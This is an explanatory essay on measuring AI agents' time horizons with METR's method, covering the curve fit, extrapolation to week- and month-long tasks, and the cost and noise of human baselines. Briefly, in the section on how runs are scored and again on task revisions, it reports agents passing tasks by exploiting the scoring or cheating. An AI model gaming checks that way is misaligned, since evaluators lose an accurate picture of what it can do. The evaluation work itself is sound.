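# Can AI agents' time horizons be measured at weeks and months?

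## What a time horizon is and how it is measured

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. An agent is an AI model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools such as a command line and lets it work through many steps without a person intervening.

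The time horizon measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as a measure that would outlast any single benchmark. Benchmark scores have no common unit, and the best models soon reach the top of each scale, so researchers had no good way to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. The time horizon compares models in hours of human work. A month-long task, or work-month, is 167 hours of one person's working time.

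### From timed people to a success curve

Researchers measure a time horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, running the agent several times on each task, and fitting a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task.

The original task suite of March 2025, TH1 for short, had 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 were software tasks from HCAST that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were research-engineering problems in machine learning from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours. The other 66 were single-step software tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so that models from before 2023 could pass some of the tasks. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to rewrite a trading backtester so that it runs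 about 30 times faster. An automatic check decides success on every task, which is called algorithmic scoring.

To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to make timed attempts, called baselines. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful baselines, so baselines of two and eight hours give a length of four hours, rather than the five hours an ordinary average would give. Where METR had no usable baseline, as with 21 of the HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the length. These human times are noisy, but the noise seems to matter more for single horizons than for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the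 times in several ways, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

Baseliners start a task with no prior context and have the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. A "month-long task" therefore means one that would take a newcomer a month. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, although the gap presumably narrows over a month as the newcomer learns.

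The agent then attempts every task repeatedly, about eight times in the 2025 study and six in METR's current procedure. Each run ends when the agent finishes or reaches its limit on time or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, for instance, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. This process gives a success rate for each task, which can be compared with the time the task takes a human.

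### The formula

METR models those success rates with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task, t is the task's length, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. A larger slope β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The human data fix t, so the fit estimates only h and β. For each agent separately, it chooses the pair of values that makes the observed passes and fails most probable. Each task is weighted by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

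METR adapted its approach from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. In those tests, a question's difficulty is estimated from how often test-takers get it right. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it can state the result in hours.

Because the formula uses logarithms, it also assumes that going from one hour to two is as hard for an agent as going from ten hours to twenty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the relation between human time and AI difficulty curve to fit the data. The relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.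 The finding is mildly reassuring for longer tasks, but it covers only lengths for which tasks existed.

Other success probabilities follow from the same two numbers. Writing out σ turns the model into

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h this gives one half, whatever the slope. For the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

(t/h)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so t = h(1/4)^(1/β)

The general version, for any p, is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

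Take an agent with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. The 12 hours match what METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026. Then 1/β is 1.67, and 1/4 raised to that power is 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, or 71 minutes. An agent with even odds on a day and a half of work is dependable, in this fairly loose sense, only on tasks of about an hour. With a steeper slope of 1.2 the 80% horizon would be 3.8 hours. The same formula fills in the rest of the curve for the original example:

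| Task length | Predicted success (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a work week) | 33% |
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 17% |

The last two rows, for a week and a month, are unreliable. The suite used for the Opus 4.6 estimate had no task longer than 30 hours, so those figures are only extrapolated from the curve. At a 99% success rate, the formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not publish horizons at that level because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

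### How to read the number

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can run unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in only a few. Running for a week doesn't show that an agent has a week-long horizon, since it may have spent the week on something a person could do in an afternoon.

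OpenAI's model o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes in the 2025 study, but it completed several tasks of more than four hours and failed some shorter ones. The horizon is therefore not the longest task an agent can manage, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it that way before explaining the curve-fitting correctly. The time a task takes humans explains only part of what makes it hard for an agent, and the 50% success rate is an average over tasks with very different results. METR reports that GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

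All of these figures are for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A week-long horizon on METR's tasks would not mean an agent could do a week of somebody's job.

### When week-long and month-long tasks fall due

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and o3's was 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Some news reports give the original chart's doubling time as four months, which is too short for the full period, though progress in 2024 was faster than the average. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks (TH1.1) and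 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, at 196 days.

The models caught up with the larger suite within months. Fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes, so the suite must contain tasks well beyond the agent's horizon. The longest task in the 2025 study, at 30 hours, was about 16 times o3's horizon, but 30 hours was only two and a half times Opus 4.6's. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

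METR responded with a harder suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

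Some press accounts of the same update refer to a work week, which is 40 hours, not 27. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits the claim to The Information and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models, but gives no task suite or success probability. The claim could still be consistent with METR's figure. With a 27-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 used above, the formula gives a 44% chance of success on a 40-hour task, so such a model would finish many week-long tasks without having a week-long horizon. If the claim instead refers to a horizon on TH1.1, that horizon is longer than any task in the suite and far above the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its estimates, so 27 hours is the safer starting point.

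From there the arithmetic is short. The time needed to reach a horizon H is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between 27 hours and H:

months = 3.6 × log₂(H/27)

A 40-hour work week is 1.48 times 27 hours, or 0.57 doublings, which would take about 2 months. A 167-hour work-month is 6.19 times 27 hours, or 2.63 doublings, which would take about 9.5 months. Counting from the date of the post, 20 November 2026, the best public models would have a week-long horizon in late January 2027 and a month-long one in early September. These dates illustrate what measurement would have to keep up with and are not a forecast, since the doubling time may not hold. At the older pace of 207 days per doubling, the same steps would take about 4 and 18 months. When Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend in 2025, they got a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

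The tasks would have to exist sooner than those dates suggest. TH1's longest task was 16 times o3's horizon. At that ratio, a suite for measuring a 27-hour horizon would include tasks of about 440 hours, or more than two and a half work-months. Even at the much smaller ratio between TH1.1's longest task and Opus 4.6's horizon, it would need tasks of nearly 70 hours. METR has few tasks that long, because most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was too noisy to take literally. Cotra also doubted that colleagues at METR could build similar software tasks fast enough to measure the best agents through the end of the year, and guessed that the true horizon on such tasks would exceed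 100 hours by then.

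## What makes a single task a month long

A suite that can measure month-long horizons needs tasks of about 167 hours, but 167 hours of work isn't always a single task. An agent that spent a month answering unrelated support requests would show only that it can answer support requests. METR requires a task to be coherent, self-contained, and not trivially split into parts that people could do independently. By this rule, 1,000 separate one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching 10 million words of text for a few particular phrases isn't a long task either, because many people could each search a portion. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts.

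The rule concerns how much each step of a task depends on the steps before it. We can make this exact by dividing the task into steps and noting which ones need the results of others. The total work is the sum of all the steps' durations. The longest chain, which project planners call the critical path, is the sequence of dependent steps that takes the most time, and no team, however large, can finish faster than that. The 1,000 math problems have 1,000 hours of total work and a longest chain of one hour. If every fix depends on the previous one, a month of debugging has 167 hours of total work and a longest chain of 167 hours.

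A baseline measures total work, since one person does every step. But in a January note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, lead author of the 2025 study, described a time horizon as the amount of serial human labor an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" suggests counting only the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. The two measures are nearly the same for a one-hour task but can differ greatly for a month-long one.

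A bundle of independent problems can still be hard if the agent has to solve all of them. If an agent solves each of n problems with probability p, failures are independent and it gets no retries, it solves them all with probability pⁿ. To have a 50% chance of solving 1,000 one-hour problems, it would need a 99.93% success rate on each. For a month-long project made of four independent week-long parts, it would need 84% on each part. Such a bundle measures reliability on shorter tasks, which researchers can measure more cheaply by using the shorter tasks themselves.

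### The rule on harder cases

Debugging can be a single month-long task only when the bugs are connected. A backlog of 80 unrelated bugs that take two hours each fills about a month of work, but it is 80 separate two-hour tasks.

Even connected debugging, which people can't do side by side, might be done in relay. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide up reasoning, describes workers with limited time who each leave notes for a successor, provided the notes can be written and read in the time available. Suppose a new person takes over the debugging every eight hours and spends two of those hours on notes. A job that would take one person 21 working days then takes 28 shifts. The relay fails when a successor needs more than a shift just to catch up. At that point no number of one-day workers could finish the job, which is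 perhaps the clearest sense in which a task is longer than a day, but METR's rule does not test for it.

A large software project is harder to classify. At the start nobody can split it trivially, because nobody yet knows what the parts are or how they fit together. Once someone has written a design, several people can build the parts at once. The answer therefore depends largely on how much of the design is already in the instructions. Cotra points to agents that wrote a C compiler and a web browser and ported a large game, all of which would have taken a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but went well beyond what a 12-hour horizon would suggest. Cotra describes these jobs as very well specified, and a detailed specification already contains some of the design work. A task author can thus shorten the longest chain considerably by writing fuller instructions, even though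 most of the 167 hours of work remain.

Formal proofs, which a computer checks line by line, show the same effect more clearly. If a mathematician has stated every intermediate lemma, other people can prove the lemmas separately, and can even use one before anyone has proved it. The longest chain of dependent steps in a month of total work might then take only a few days. Choosing the definitions and lemmas is much harder to divide, because a poor choice early on can force people to redo what they built on it. Formalizing a theorem from scratch is therefore a different task from formalizing it from an outline, even if both end in the same proof.

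The best candidate for a task that is long in itself is a mathematician's year of work on one conjecture, which Cotra offers as a possible example. But if the mathematician spent the year trying 50 unrelated ideas, one a week, 50 mathematicians could have tried them all in a week. The task was a year long only if each failure shaped the next attempt. Whether it did is hard to judge even afterward, and another mathematician might have found a route that took a month.

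### Cotra's argument that long work divides

Cotra suspects that such cases are rare, and that the time horizon may start to lose its meaning once tasks take several weeks. Cotra argues that it would be hopeless to split a one-hour task, such as debugging one failing test, line by line among different people, because the right next step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, but its parts keep affecting one another and one person would probably still finish it fastest. Dividing the work starts to help when a task takes a month, because a design document or a list of tickets can keep the project in order and several people working in parallel may finish sooner than one. Projects that take years of labor nearly always can and should be divided.

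Cotra infers that very few tasks intrinsically take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. Most large software projects might be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each, much as a 100-question arithmetic test is a collection of 100 thirty-second tasks. In the extreme case, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying out the parts. An agent with a month-long horizon would then have much the same ability as one with a year-long horizon.

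The fact that people divide long projects is weak evidence that those projects are not really long tasks. Companies divide projects because they want them sooner and have the staff, even though this may take more labor and give a less consistent result. Tickets and design documents also help someone working alone, so their existence doesn't show that the parts are independent. Cotra offers only familiar examples of software work and doesn't measure how well projects of different lengths can be divided.

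Cotra also doubts the extreme version. People on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, in ways that tickets don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that understanding to carry it out might itself be a two-month task. If that guess is about right, month-long tasks would exist in the strict sense, because the planning alone would take more than 300 hours, but many of them would be the planning stages of larger projects. At the same one-to-three ratio, a 167-hour project would contain about 56 hours of planning, and a project would need to be three months long to contain a month of it.

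METR's rule excludes only work that splits trivially into smaller tasks, so a month-long software project still counts as one task even if a good manager could divide it. The definition therefore still works for month-long tasks, but the resulting time horizon reflects both how long the work is and how easily it can be divided.

### Team time

One response, proposed by Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham, is to measure a task by the calendar time a large team would need. This is meant to be a better proxy for the task's intrinsic difficulty than the time one person needs alone. According to Cotra, the two times have been very similar on METR's tasks so far.

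A made-up online shop shows how they come apart. One person could build it in a work-month. A team of four needs someone to settle the design first, then builds the four main parts at the same time:

| Stage | Solo time | Team time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and shared data model | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Reading the design and agreeing on details | none | 4 hours |
| Checkout (32), inventory (28), catalog (24), accounts (20) | 104 hours | 32 hours |
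| Joining the parts and testing | 38 hours | 38 hours |
| Total | 167 hours | 99 hours |

The solo developer takes a little over four work weeks and the team about two and a half. The team uses more labor, 183 hours in all, because four people each spend four hours on the design. If the project had four more parts of the same sizes and the team had four more people, solo time would rise to 271 hours, but team time would stay at 99 hours unless designing and joining the parts took longer, which in practice they would to some extent.

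If Cunningham is right, the choice between solo and team time has a large effect on trends. Suppose agents' horizons doubled at a steady pace in team time, and solo time grew as the square of team time beyond a day or so. Each doubling in team time would then quadruple solo time, so a doubling time of 3.6 months in team time would be 1.8 months in solo time, which METR reports. If the conjecture holds, Cotra expects solo horizons to start growing faster than exponentially at around their current length. Part of that acceleration would come from measuring in solo time, but a reader of the chart could easily attribute all of it to faster progress.

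Team time depends on the size of the team. Two people would need 119 hours for the shop, and four need 99. It also depends on how well someone divides the work, so a better manager makes the same task shorter. And it doesn't measure how much labor an agent could replace, which an employer would want to know. Solo time seems the better unit, with an estimate of team time recorded beside it to show where the two differ.

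### Whose hours, and which hours

A work-month counts working time. Kwa and colleagues set it at 167 hours, rather than the 720 hours in a 30-day month, because people can't work around the clock. By coincidence, 167 hours is almost exactly the length of a calendar week (168 hours), so it is easy to mistake an agent's week of nonstop running for a month of human work. Measuring a task's length also requires a rule for counting waiting time. If a developer starts a three-day training run and does other work in the meantime, the run adds three days of calendar time to the task but hardly any working time. Measuring a team's time doesn't avoid this problem, since a team also waits for training runs.

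Task lengths are also measured in a newcomer's hours, and for a month-long task it matters how the newcomer spends them. Suppose learning an existing project takes a fixed 100 hours. A newcomer's work-month of 167 hours then includes only 67 hours of what an insider would consider the actual job, and an insider's month of work would take the newcomer 267 hours. If the newcomer instead stayed five times slower throughout, which is the low end of the gap on METR's own repairs, an insider's month would take 835 hours. A month-long task on a new project might involve almost no such learning. Tasks with very different amounts of learning could therefore all be labeled 167 hours, although an agent that reads code quickly would presumably find those that are mostly reading easier.

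One reason Kwa and colleagues chose a month is that new hires finish onboarding and start to be useful around then, so an agent with a month-long horizon might be able to learn a project as an employee does and then do insiders' work too. The reasoning is suggestive but loose, since onboarding can take from a few weeks to more than a year. It also applies only if the tasks involve learning an existing project, so a suite of month-long projects started from scratch would not test it.

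The choice of people for the human baseline changes the measured time horizon in other fields too. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR-style horizons to Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. The paper treats these horizons as benchmark-specific summaries because they depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks.

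Month-long work also raises the question of how much help the worker gets, which short tasks avoid. Kwa notes in the METR piece that most months-long tasks people do require collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent could replace someone who gets normal feedback from a manager or that it could do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person, so Kwa concludes that there is no right answer. The same ambiguity exists at a month. A developer who shows a client the shop every Friday has a different task from one who delivers it after four weeks without contact, and a suite would have to specify which one it includes.

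### Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

Even a precisely defined month is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. METR researcher David Rein said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that the time-horizon measure is meant to factor out expertise, which other benchmarks already cover, and to more closely reflect something like the number of actions a task requires. He finds a count of actions more intuitive but has had trouble making one work in practice.

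Factoring out expertise can make tasks of very different difficulty count as equally long. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, observed that people who can solve a certain kind of differential equation may take about as long as others take to multiply two two-digit numbers, although far fewer people can solve the equation. METR's standard definition gives both tasks the same length because it uses only the times of people who succeed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extended the method to other fields, instead assigned longer times to tasks that people often failed, where data were available. The two definitions could give quite different lengths for month-long tasks if many people fail or give up.

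Human effort can also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for machines. Rein's example is multiplying ten-digit numbers, which was slow, paid work for people in the 1940s and soon became trivial for computers. METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and current models' success rates on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly reflect hours of work, and Kwa does not know why the correlation is missing. METR also found only a weak relation between human time and model success on video-understanding tasks.

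On METR's software tasks the relation is strong. To examine its shape, Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen gave each AI model an ability score α and each task a difficulty score θ:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

Here p is the probability of success and β is a slope that all the models share. The difficulty of a task that takes people time t is

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The function f gives the typical difficulty of tasks of a given length. The other two terms let a family of related tasks, or a single task, be harder or easier than its length suggests. METR's logistic model in effect makes f a straight line. Fithian and Nguyen used a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can bend but never fall. They also allowed for the tendency of repeated runs to end the same way. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task should have been all passes or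 all failures, but 83% were.

They tested whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fit. The curve's estimates were more accurate than a straight line's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two gave nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the correction hardly changes recent horizons.

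Those weaker models have time horizons in or near the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where human time predicted success poorly. A model with a 15-minute horizon was therefore only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at every task length.

Fithian and Nguyen also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore behave more like a general ability score expressed in hours than like the task length at which a model has even odds of success. Such a score would be good enough for following a trend, but less satisfactory for claiming that an agent has even odds on a month's work, because that claim requires the hours to measure task length.

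Fithian warns that f could become unusually flat or steep beyond the present range of task lengths, and that checks based on a straight line would not detect the change. If Cotra is right that month-long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, and if agents can catch and repair their mistakes on each part, f should flatten somewhere between a week and a month. A small gain in ability would then raise an agent's horizon from 40 hours to 167, about two doublings, in much less than the seven months that the recent pace implies. If planning the whole project is the hard part, f could steepen instead, and horizons would stall while agents kept improving. The longest tasks Fithian and Nguyen analyzed take 30 hours, so their data can't show which will happen.

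## Timing people on month-long tasks

To check whether difficulty keeps rising with human time beyond 30 hours, researchers would need longer tasks with measured human times. METR has few measured times even for day-long tasks. In TH1.1, it timed people on 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In TH1, it had timed people on 6 of 14. Fithian and Nguyen report that 29% of all TH1.1 tasks, or about 66, have times estimated by an expert. METR therefore estimated the times for roughly a fifth of the tasks under eight hours and more than four-fifths of the others.

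### How METR collects baselines

METR has found baseliners largely through professional networks and pays them by the hour, with bonuses for good results. On most tasks, baseliners work until they finish or give up, and the same scorer grades both them and the agent. Typically, about four people attempt each task in TH1.1.

For HCAST, METR collected 563 human baselines totaling more than 1,500 hours, an average of under three hours each. For RE-Bench, it collected 71 attempts by 61 experts, fixing the time at eight hours and recording the score each person reached. A fixed time makes the cost and finishing date predictable. The same design could work for a month-long task if the task's score rises gradually with progress.

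Many of people's attempts fail. In the 2025 study, only 286 of the 558 baselines (51%) on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, even though few of the tasks were longer than a day's work.

### What changes when an attempt lasts a month

Someone with a full-time job can fit an eight-hour attempt into a weekend, but a 167-hour attempt requires a month of leave or a gap between contracts. At ten hours a week, it would take almost 17 weeks, which is longer than the recent 3.6-month doubling time of agents' time horizons. People also fall ill, take other jobs and lose interest. If a tenth of the remaining participants left each week for reasons unrelated to the task, more than a third would be gone after four weeks.

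Hourly pay also works less well on long attempts. A baseliner who is stuck after two weeks loses nothing by giving up and starting another paid task, and one who is making progress has little reason to hurry. Paying only for success would fix this, but few people would accept a 50% chance of earning nothing for a month's work. A compromise is to pay by the hour and add a large bonus for success. At $100 an hour, a month's attempt costs $16,700, so a $5,000 bonus would raise a successful baseliner's pay by 30%.

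Faults in the tasks become expensive too. When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. Some of those changes would make earlier human times unusable. If a third of a set of month-long tasks turned out to have similar faults after people had attempted them, those baselines might have to be repeated. It would be much cheaper to look for faults by running agents on the tasks first, and to hire baseliners only once the tasks had stopped changing.

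### What thirty tasks would cost

Suppose a suite needs 30 month-long tasks with three successful baselines each. Assume that every attempt lasts 167 hours, half of attempts fail, and baseliners earn $100 an hour. Each task then needs six attempts on average:

30 tasks × 6 attempts × 167 hours = 30,060 hours

That is 15 person-years of work and about $3 million in pay, excluding bonuses, recruitment and the researchers' own time. The hours are about 20 times what METR collected for HCAST and 12 times the total used in the 2025 study.

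The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,060 | $3.0 million |
| Failed attempts stop halfway | 22,545 | $2.3 million |
| Only a quarter of attempts succeed | 60,120 | $6.0 million |
| Baseliners earn $300 an hour | 30,060 | $9.0 million |
| One successful baseline per task | 10,020 | $1.0 million |

A government or a large AI company could pay any of these amounts, but finishing quickly enough would be harder. Thirty full-time baseliners would take six months to make 180 attempts, and at the recent pace horizons would more than triple in that time, from 27 hours to about 86. Finishing within one doubling time would take 50 people, all with the right skills and available at the same time.

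Some tasks would also need a second round of attempts. If each task gets six attempts and each attempt has a 50% chance of success, about a third of tasks will end up with fewer than three successes. Researchers would learn which tasks these were only after the first round had finished, and recruiting more people for those ten or so tasks would add at least another month. They could save time by starting extra attempts at the outset, but they would then pay for some they didn't need.

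### Noise in the human times

People differ a lot in speed, so even three baselines per task can give a noisy estimate of its length. In March 2026 METR measured this noise using tasks that more than one person had completed. About 80% of single baselines were within a factor of three of the task's true length, which METR approximated by the geometric mean. Researchers' estimates were less accurate, with 80% within a factor of four. Alexander Barry, who wrote that analysis, also reported a secondhand figure that only 60% of estimates for some tasks were within a factor of three of the average baseline. METR's noise model implies about 70%.

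The model treats errors as multiplicative. The natural logarithm of the ratio between measured and true length has a standard deviation of 0.78 for one baseline and 1.05 for an estimate. With n independent baselines, the 0.78 shrinks to 0.78/√n. Applied to a task labeled 167 hours, and assuming that month-long attempts are as noisy as shorter ones, this gives:

| How researchers set the length | 80% range | Expected baseliner hours |
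|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 43 to 641 hours | none |
| One successful baseline | 61 to 454 hours | 334 |
| Three successful baselines | 94 to 297 hours | 1,002 |
| Six successful baselines | 111 to 251 hours | 2,004 |

A task that an expert estimates at a month could therefore take as little as a week or as long as nearly four months. Nobody knows whether the noise is the same for tasks this long. A person's good and bad days might average out over a month, but a poor design decision in the first week could add two weeks of work later.

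Errors in estimated task lengths partly cancel across a suite, but the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones that researchers overestimated. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that take 10 hours and 10 that take 40 hours, and researchers' estimates are as noisy as METR's. They would estimate about nine tasks at 40 hours or more, and about four of those would really take 10 hours. An agent that completed these four would appear to succeed at week-long work.

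METR tried two ways of measuring the effect. One was to cap every task length at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The other was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", a statistical method that adds further noise to data in order to infer what the data would look like with none. METR's researchers generated 200 noisier copies of the task lengths at each of several noise levels and recalculated the horizons. They then fitted the relation

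horizon with extra noise / observed horizon = exp(cλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, scaled so that λ = 1 adds as much variance as the data already contain, and c is a constant estimated from the simulations. In theory, setting λ = −1 removes the original noise and gives an adjusted horizon of exp(−c) times the observed one.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the adjustment lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. Its 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes, because that figure is more sensitive to long tasks with labels that are too short. Other success curves gave adjusted 50% horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The standard curve gave 5 hours 20 minutes when fitted only to the tasks METR keeps private. Noise made little difference for models before Opus 4.5 because their 50% horizons were well below the length of the longest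 tasks.

These corrections are rough because they extrapolate toward zero noise, where no data exist. In the simulations for Opus 4.6, doubling the noise variance sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR judged that noise might inflate the best models' 50% horizons enough to warrant reducing them by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A suite of month-long tasks with mostly estimated completion times would have the same problem if agents' horizons were again close to the length of its longest tasks.

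### The attempts that fail

METR discards failed baselines, which creates a survivorship bias. The people who succeed tend to be faster, so the task appears to take less time than a typical baseliner would need. The agent then gets credit for a shorter task, which makes its measured horizon too low.

If six people would need 80, 120, 160, 200, 300 and 400 hours for the same task and the limit is 200 hours, four will finish. The geometric mean of their times is 132 hours, compared with 182 for all six. Researchers can correct most of this underestimate by treating the two failures as times of "more than 200 hours", as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends. With METR's figure of 0.78 for the spread between people, this method gives about 185 hours.

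The method works well for people who run out of time. It works less well when someone submits a wrong answer after 20 hours, because that person might have needed another day or might never have succeeded. On month-long tasks, some people would also leave for a new job, and researchers could learn little about the task from their departures. Researchers would have to record why each attempt ended, which matters less when most attempts take an afternoon.

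In a reanalysis published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times for every task were off in the same direction, by as much as two people typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the date of reaching a month-long horizon would shift by more than four months in either direction.

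The corrections for failures and for noise shift the horizon estimate in opposite directions. If both applied in full to Opus 4.6, its horizon would be 80 to 95% of METR's published figure. Relying on this offset would be unwise, because the two analyses use different methods and there is no reason to expect the biases to stay in balance on longer tasks.

The doubling time is more robust, because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, so the trend keeps its slope. An error that grows with task length is different. Suppose the measured length is proportional to the true length raised to a power a. Horizons change in the same way, and

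measured doubling time = true doubling time / a

One likely source of such an error is that METR may have assigned stronger baseliners to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this but asked METR for the data needed to do so. If the people on one-hour tasks were typical and those on month-long tasks were twice as fast as typical, a would be about 0.86, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months would appear as 4.2 months. The concern seems even more serious for month-long tasks, because researchers spending $16,700 on an attempt have good reason to choose the person most likely to finish.

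### Comparing agents with people who also fail

People's success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, so an agent could outperform skilled people on a long task and still fall short of the 50% threshold. For example, if only 30% of skilled people completed a month-long task and an agent completed it 35% of the time, the task would still be beyond the agent's 50% horizon.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing agents with people's success rates at each task length. On this measure, agents' horizons grew faster than METR's 50% trend, which had a doubling time of 6.8 months over the same period. The analysis estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that agents would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR has given the human success rates little emphasis because its baseliners had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and some who failed might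 have succeeded with stronger incentives. The essay responds that even imperfect human data give a better idea of progress toward human-level work than a fixed threshold for all task lengths.

The comparison is sensible in principle, but it needs much better data than METR's current method does. Let people's success follow the same kind of curve as an agent's, with half of them succeeding at length h₁ and a slope of β₁, while the agent has a 50% horizon of h₂ and a slope of β₂. The two curves cross at

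log t = (β₂ log h₂ − β₁ log h₁)/(β₂ − β₁)

If the agent's slope is steeper, t is the task length up to which the agent does at least as well as people. When the slopes are similar, the denominator is close to zero, so small changes in the data change t a lot. For example, an agent might have a horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6, while people have a slope of 0.5. If half the people succeed on 40-hour tasks, the agent matches them on tasks of up to 3.8 hours. If half succeed on 20-hour tasks instead, the agent matches them up to 121 hours. The human success rate on month-long tasks differs by only 7 percentage points between these cases (33% against 26%). With six attempts per task, a few discouraged baseliners could account for that difference.

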